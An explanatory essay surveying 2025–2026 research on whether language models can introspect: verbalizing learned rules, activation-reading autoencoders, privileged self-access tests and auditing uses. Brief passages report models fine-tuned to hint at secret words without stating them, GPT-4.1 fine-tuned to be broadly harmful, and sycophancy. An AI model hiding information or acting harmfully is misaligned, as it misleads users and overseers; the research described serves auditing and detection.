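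A fairer comparison would give an equally capable outsider the same internal information. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a version of this test in which models learned to describe features inside a target model. The target model explained its own features better than other models did, including larger ones. If the task only required skill at putting internal information into words, a more capable model should have done better. The target model's advantage could still come from a better match between the explainer and the network it reads. A feature is also much simpler than a procedure, so the result may not extend to procedures.

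### Reading the hidden steps directly

Researchers can also try to turn a model's internal activity into text without relying on the model's own account. A natural language autoencoder, introduced in 2026, does this with two modified copies of a model. The first, the verbalizer, turns a pattern of activity into a short description. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction.

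If such a tool found "the difference is 4" inside a model doing Subtracted Table Lookup, we would know that the model had computed the step it failed to mention. However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the pattern. The description could still be wrong about what the pattern does, just as a nickname can identify a person without describing them.

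In June 2026, researchers tested these tools on reasoning within a single pass. They gave about 900 school competition problems to Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, and required an immediate answer. They then read the activity at the last point before the answer. Gemma got 15 percent of the problems right and Llama 18 percent, so the researchers focused on the 123 easiest problems, where both models got 45 right.

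In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description mentioned the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with some irrelevant material. Few descriptions were that coherent. Of Gemma's 763 wrong answers on the full set, only two had a description that clearly suggested a mistake that led to the answer.

One of those two problems asked for the smallest n for which 2^n + 1 and 2^n − 1 are both composite, meaning not prime. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The description referred to Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the researchers edited the description and pushed Gemma's activity in the corresponding direction, it answered 6. This correction does not prove that the tool had found the mistake, because across 65 problems, such edits corrected 11 answers, and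 edits borrowed from a different problem corrected 10. Almost any disturbance may have been enough to change an uncertain answer.

The researchers could not rule out that the verbalizer was guessing the problem and the answer from the activity and making up plausible steps between them. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with an earlier kind of tool, which could sometimes answer without being given any internal activity. So a blank or muddled description from these tools is not evidence that a model skipped a step.

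Verbalizers do better with a single hidden word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) covers twelve models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Verbalizers trained only on the original models named the word at 14 to 27 percent of the positions in the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's and put the difference into words, which recovered the secret word for most of their models. The same subtraction could help with learned rules, because it removes much of what the model was doing before fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that it can recover a sequence of steps.

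### The model is too small

Readers of *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* suspected that model size explained the failures. To test this, an experimenter would teach the same rule to several sizes of one model family, train each to the same accuracy and compare their descriptions. Atkinson and colleagues ran a similar test with preferences, and only their 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model began to report them. Both models that Ryd's team used were smaller than that.

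With introspection adapters, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7 percent in the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 percent in the one with 14 billion. Without the adapters, it stayed below 10 percent at every size Shenoy and colleagues tested. Within this range, larger models were easier to train to report what they had learned, but they were no more likely to do so without an adapter.

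The adapter result has two possible causes. The larger Qwen3 models may have stored their behaviors in a more readable form, or they may have been better at putting the same information into words. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) notes that when a model interprets itself, enlarging the model also enlarges the interpreter. Having one fixed model read the internal activity of each Qwen3 model could help separate the two causes.

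Larger models can report simple changes in themselves. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on data that made it broadly harmful, then on data that reversed the change. With no examples of its behavior in the prompt, the model rated itself as significantly more harmful after the first fine-tuning than before it or after the second. But harmfulness is a familiar trait, and rating it is much easier than stating a rule. Nobody appears to have repeated the lookup task or Hot Square Capture with a frontier model from 2026, so we cannot tell from the failures of Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b whether such a model would fail too.

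## What it shows when a model succeeds

Suppose a model has learned to label mips and togs, and in a new conversation it states that a mip's last digit is larger than its first. Copies trained on other rules never state this, so we can rule out guessing. The model has learned something from its examples and can put it into words. We still don't know how it produced the sentence, and the answer affects how far we can trust its reports when we can't check them against a known rule.

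### Three routes to a correct report

The model may have inferred the rule from text in its context, such as labelled numbers in the prompt or labels it gave earlier in the conversation.

A model that succeeds may also have a stored self-description. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the model labels numbers correctly, and the same adjustments may make it more likely to produce a sentence about last digits when someone asks about mips. The training examples would then cause both the labels and the sentence, but the sentence would not depend on the process that produces the labels. People know some things about themselves this way. Someone who says "I snore" is usually repeating what others have told them.

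Finally, the model may read its own internal states. Its description then draws on the same information that produces the labels, so changing that information would also change the description.

Betley and colleagues could not tell whether their risk-seeking models had a stored self-description or were reading their own states. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a post from November 2025, points out that many kinds of experiment have this problem. An intervention such as fine-tuning can make a model's report accurate without the state it describes causing the report.

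### What each design can rule out

Asking in a new conversation removes the model's earlier answers, and random values stop it from working out the answer by common sense. Neither precaution stops the model from relying on a stored self-description, which comes from training and is available in any conversation. Retraining the model on a different rule doesn't show whether it relies on one, because the new examples could replace the old description along with the old behavior.

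A better test changes the model's internal states while keeping the text and the training the same. For the mip task, researchers could look for the parts of the network that compare the two digits and switch them off. If the model could no longer label numbers but still stated the rule, it would have stored the description elsewhere. If it lost both abilities but could still answer other questions, that would favor the view that it reads its internal states to describe the rule.

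*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment of this type. Researchers told several Claude models in the prompt that "thoughts" might be injected into the models' activity, and in some trials they added a pattern that represented a concept. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, detected the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In one case, the pattern came from text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting. It detected the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

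Training could not have stored a description of something that the experimenter added moments earlier. For this reason, *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* identifies this experiment as the only one its authors know of that effectively rules out the problem. However, noticing one concept is much easier than describing a learned rule.

| Design | Inference from visible text | Stored self-description |
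|---|---|---|
| Ask in a new conversation without examples | Excludes it, apart from clues in the question | Leaves it open |
| Train on random values | Excludes answers based on common sense | Leaves it open |
| Compare with another model trained on the same evidence | Excludes it if the first model does better | Excludes only what the other model could also learn |
| Change the internal state and keep the text the same | Excludes it | Excludes it if the report follows the change |

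### Privileged access and the test for it

The third design in the table tests for privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that an outside observer who sees the same inputs and outputs lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as a human example. You can tell you are hungry without watching your own behavior, but other people have to go by what you do.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known version of this comparison in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. They fine-tuned one model to make these predictions about itself and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8 percent of the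 time. In another pairing, the model predicting itself was correct 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 36.6 percent for the other model.

The researchers then changed a model's behavior with further fine-tuning but gave it no new training in predicting itself. Its predictions matched its new behavior in 35.4 percent of cases and its old behavior in 21.7 percent. If it had only memorized facts about itself, its predictions should have matched the old behavior better. The method failed on harder tasks, including predictions about long outputs and about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

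A model could make the successful predictions by silently answering the hypothetical question and picking out the second character of its answer. In a discussion under *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a skeptical reader suggested that the fine-tuned models only rephrase the question, turning "What would the third letter of your answer be?" into "What is the third letter of the answer?"

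Singh and colleagues accept that silent answering gives a model information that an outsider lacks, but this information would not be enough for the model to put a rule into words. A model that silently labels 274 as "mip" would still have to label many more numbers and compare them before it could say what mips have in common.

### When the outsider is nearly identical

A model can also be bad at predicting another model just because the two are different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise this objection to the experiment by Binder and colleagues. To control for it, they compared 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were very similar, such as versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. They did not fine-tune any of the models.

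They used pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model's direct preference for sentence S₁ over S₂ is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities it gives them:

ΔDirect = log *P*(S₁) − log *P*(S₂).

The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better and measured how strongly it favored one reply over the other, which they call ΔMeta. If a model has privileged access to its own preferences, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows the ΔDirect of a nearly identical model.

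The models usually chose the grammatical sentence in both their replies and their measured preferences, so they understood the question. But on the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough to be informative, the correlation between replies and preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Each model's replies matched the preferences of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own preferences no better than this similarity would predict. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, had the same outcome, even for nonsense sentences, where there is no correct answer for the models to agree on.

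Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. They also tested what models can do without practice, whereas Binder and colleagues trained theirs to make predictions. Training may therefore create an ability that models lack by default, or similarity may explain part of the advantage that Binder and colleagues measured.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard, which requires a model's report to be more reliable than any a third party could produce with the same computation or less. Reports about sampling temperature, such as Gemini's, don't meet this standard, because another model given the same prompt and text can estimate the temperature just as accurately.

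Whether access counts as privileged also depends on what the outsider is allowed to see. Someone who reads only the question cannot work out the random weights that Plunkett and colleagues planted in the model. But as Singh and colleagues point out, someone who can collect enough of the model's choices can estimate those weights, which is how the experimenters measured them.

### Describing internal features

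*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* applies this comparison to descriptions of features inside a target model, Llama 3.1 8B. A feature might respond to the names of cities, for example. The researchers inserted each feature into the explaining model's input as if it were a word. They graded each description by how well it predicted when the feature would be active, on a scale where 100 means perfect correlation.

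The researchers trained the models only on features, then tested them on new features, complete patterns of activity, and the difference between two patterns.

| Explaining model | New features | Complete patterns | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after practice in matching the smaller model's activity | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
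| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained complete patterns and differences much better than Qwen3-8B or the far larger Llama 3.1 70B. But Llama 3 8B, a separate model with the same architecture, did about as well. The advantage seems to come from similar internal activity, which fits the objection by Song and colleagues. Singh and colleagues likewise attribute the advantage to architecture. Unlike a model that already works with its own patterns, an outside model has to learn to translate them.

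The advantage is useful in practice whatever its source. With 0.8 percent of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71 percent of its final score, while Qwen3-8B reached 35 percent of its final score, which was also lower than Llama's.

Two further tests gave less clear results. In the first, the researchers inserted a pattern of activity into a model while it completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", and trained explaining models to predict the effect. Qwen3-8B predicted the effects on itself exactly in 64.0 percent of cases, compared with 54.1 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. For effects on Llama, Llama scored 48.6 percent and Qwen 41.7 percent. But when the researchers trained each model to explain itself without showing it the inserted pattern, Qwen still scored 59.9 percent and Llama 45.2 percent, more than the other model scored when shown the pattern. So most of each model's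 accuracy about itself did not depend on seeing the inserted pattern.

The other test put a hint such as "Hint: A" into multiple-choice questions, and the explaining model had to predict how the answer would change without it. Qwen3-8B was exactly right 62.7 percent of the time about itself and 33.1 percent of the time about the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama was right 18.2 percent of the time about itself and 14.6 percent of the time about Qwen. The researchers count this as a form of privileged access because each model explained itself better than it explained the other. The usual test compares different explainers of the same model, and by that test Llama had no privileged access, because Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself.

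### What the input alone can reveal

Singh and colleagues used a simpler outside predictor, a classifier with no access to the model's internal processing. They reexamined an experiment in which models read short descriptions of actions, some of them morally wrong, such as someone telling a baby they hated her. Each description in the prompt had a label computed from the model's own activity, and the model had to predict the label of a new description. Success had looked like evidence that the model could monitor its activity.

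In one version, the labels largely reflected whether the action was wrong, which a model can judge from the sentence. Singh and colleagues removed this connection by shuffling the right-or-wrong labels before calculating which pattern of activity to measure. The new labels still came from the model's activity but no longer had an obvious meaning. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell to near what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

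In another version, the labels came from the main way the model's activity varied between sentences. The researchers trained classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them. With the same number of examples, the classifiers matched or beat the model.

A second experiment had the same problem. Models had to report how strongly they held a known fact against a contradictory claim, such as that France's capital is Rome. A classifier given only "France" and "Rome" could predict the labels. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right 57 percent of the time about the known fact and 50 percent about the claim, while the model was right 48 and 42 percent of the time. The classifiers probably had more training examples here, but the labels were still predictable without access to the conflict inside the network.

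These results show that the experiments could not detect whether the models had access to their own states, so the models may still have had it. A familiar control task has the same limitation when its rule is easy to guess.

### Noticing that something is unusual

Injected thoughts avoid this problem because the text stays the same. Singh and colleagues still suspected that a model might notice only that something was odd. They added trials in which they left the model's activity unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. They used open models because they could not test the original Claude models this way.

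Like Claude, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected some injections and rarely reported one in ordinary trials. But they also reported injections when only the prompt had changed. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama scored near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. General sensitivity to unusual input would explain all of these results.

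Finding where a disturbance occurred is a more specific task, but it may be easy for another reason. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activity of OLMo 3 32B while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence that was. In the best setting, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent by chance. A simple classifier was right 99.1 percent of the time using the model's activity from just before the answer. Even when the network had random, untrained weights, a classifier was right 37.2 percent of the time, which is still above chance.

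The disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to find, and a model that reports the disturbance may be unable to report anything subtler. A hidden step such as a subtraction might leave no comparable trace at the point where the model answers a question about its method.

### Stronger and weaker standards

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires more than privileged access. It also requires second-order computation, in which the model represents one of its own states and bases its report on that representation. Using internal activity does not distinguish introspection from other processing, because every layer of a network uses the activity of earlier layers. A model that recognizes an angry review also draws on internal states, but nobody calls this introspection.

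They compare the difference to that between two kinds of computer program. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number is too high might be right every time without representing anything about its own processing.

This demand is hard to test, and Singh and colleagues offer no direct test. They suggest looking for a representation that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, serves other purposes in the model (such as expressing doubt), and can be separated from simple cues like a high number.

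Other researchers use weaker, functional standards, which specify what a report must depend on but not the mechanism. According to *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes. The essay notes that this standard depends heavily on which causal processes qualify. If any causal link is enough, a model that correctly inferred its sampling temperature from its own text would count as introspecting. A stored self-description would still fail, because it and the behavior share a cause but the description doesn't depend on the behavior.

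*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes a position in between. It requires that a model's description of its state be accurate and depend on that state, but not through the model's own output. It also requires the model to have an internal representation of the state, though the paper's experiments provide only indirect evidence of one.

The practical case for a functional standard is that a report that changes whenever the relevant state changes can help someone predict or correct the model, whether or not the model represents the state as its own. The stronger standard matters for claims that a model monitors itself or is aware of its states.

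### Positive evidence from 2026

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book from October, judges the results on privileged access to be mixed. Among the positive ones, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, introduced a set of tests called Introspect-Bench. Models had to do four things without reasoning in writing about the prediction:

- predict a particular word of their own reply, up to the tenth
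- predict what they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning in writing
- identify which of five wordings of a question had produced a given reply
- guess a secret word from clues written by another copy of themselves

On average, the models tested, which included GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, predicted their own behavior better than other models did (p = 0.021), although nobody had trained them for this. This answers one criticism of Binder and colleagues, that the ability might appear only after special training.

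But Naphade and colleagues did not control for similarity, and the other models had not trained on the target's behavior, so they did not have the same evidence as the target. In the clue game, two copies of a model share the same associations, so one could understand the other's clues without any insight into itself. Nearly every model also scored above 90 percent on that game, so the scores do little to distinguish them.

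On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions of its eventual choices were closer to what it chose after written reasoning than its immediate answers were. The researchers looked for a mechanism in Qwen3-32B and found that asking the model to predict its choice spread its attention more evenly over the text. They suggest that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model may just be considering the dilemma more carefully. A good test would be to ask it for a careful answer instead of a prediction and see whether that answer comes equally close.

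*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports a similar advantage for explanations. A model's explanation of its own answer helped other models predict its behavior on related questions more than an outside model's explanation did, even when the outside model was stronger. Some models may have benefited from access to their written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, which does not produce such reasoning. But the outside models came from different families than the model they were explaining, so similarity could again be responsible.

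Atkinson and colleagues provide better evidence because they looked at what produced the reports. They trained 32 pairs of Qwen3-32B models, each pair on one character's preferences. Both models in a pair made good choices, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly added weights contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two sets of contributions. The average similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

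In the models that reported accurately, both choices and reports depended most on layer 38 of 64. In the models that reported inaccurately, reports also depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49. The researchers then kept only the added weights that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer of these weights to recover the same share of the effect.

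This is evidence that the description is not stored separately from the behavior, since the same weights contribute to both. It does not show that the model observes itself making a decision. Fine-tuning may have stored something like "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model uses both to choose a condo and to report a preference. That would count as reading under a functional standard, but it would not meet Singh and colleagues' standard.

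The measure also cannot reliably tell which group an individual model belongs to, because the two groups' scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model that reports accurately but scores low might be a "correct confabulator", whose report is true but does not come from the process it describes. The preferences in their study are also simple sums of five listed attributes, and it is still unclear whether the same signature appears for a rule the model has to put into its own words.

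### When accuracy is enough

An auditor who asks a loan model what it has learned mainly needs a correct answer. If the model replies that it favors certain postcodes, the auditor can change the postcode in a few hundred applications and see whether the decisions change. The answer is equally useful to the auditor whether it comes from a stored self-description or a reading of internal states. Introspection adapters can also be useful in this way, as long as someone checks what they report.

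Such reports can be useful even when an outsider could produce them. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge true-or-false claims about their own behavior and about each other's. Training on its own behavior made each model much better at judging new claims about itself, but the other model judged those claims just as well after training on the same data, so an auditor could use either one. The model under audit may still be more convenient to ask, since it might already be able to report a learned rule that an outsider would need many examples to discover.

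Privileged access matters when nobody can check a model's report against its behavior, as when the report describes a condition too rare to appear in tests or an intermediate step that leaves the final answer unchanged. It also matters for the claim that asking a model can reveal something that no study of its outputs could. In these cases, the auditor needs evidence that the report depends on the state it describes, because a stored description may be outdated or may never have been correct.

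To show that the mip model can state the rule, an experimenter needs correct statements in new conversations and a low guess rate. Showing that the model can describe its procedure, for instance whether it compares two digits or looks up a stored pair, also requires looking inside the network, changing the procedure and checking whether the description changes too.
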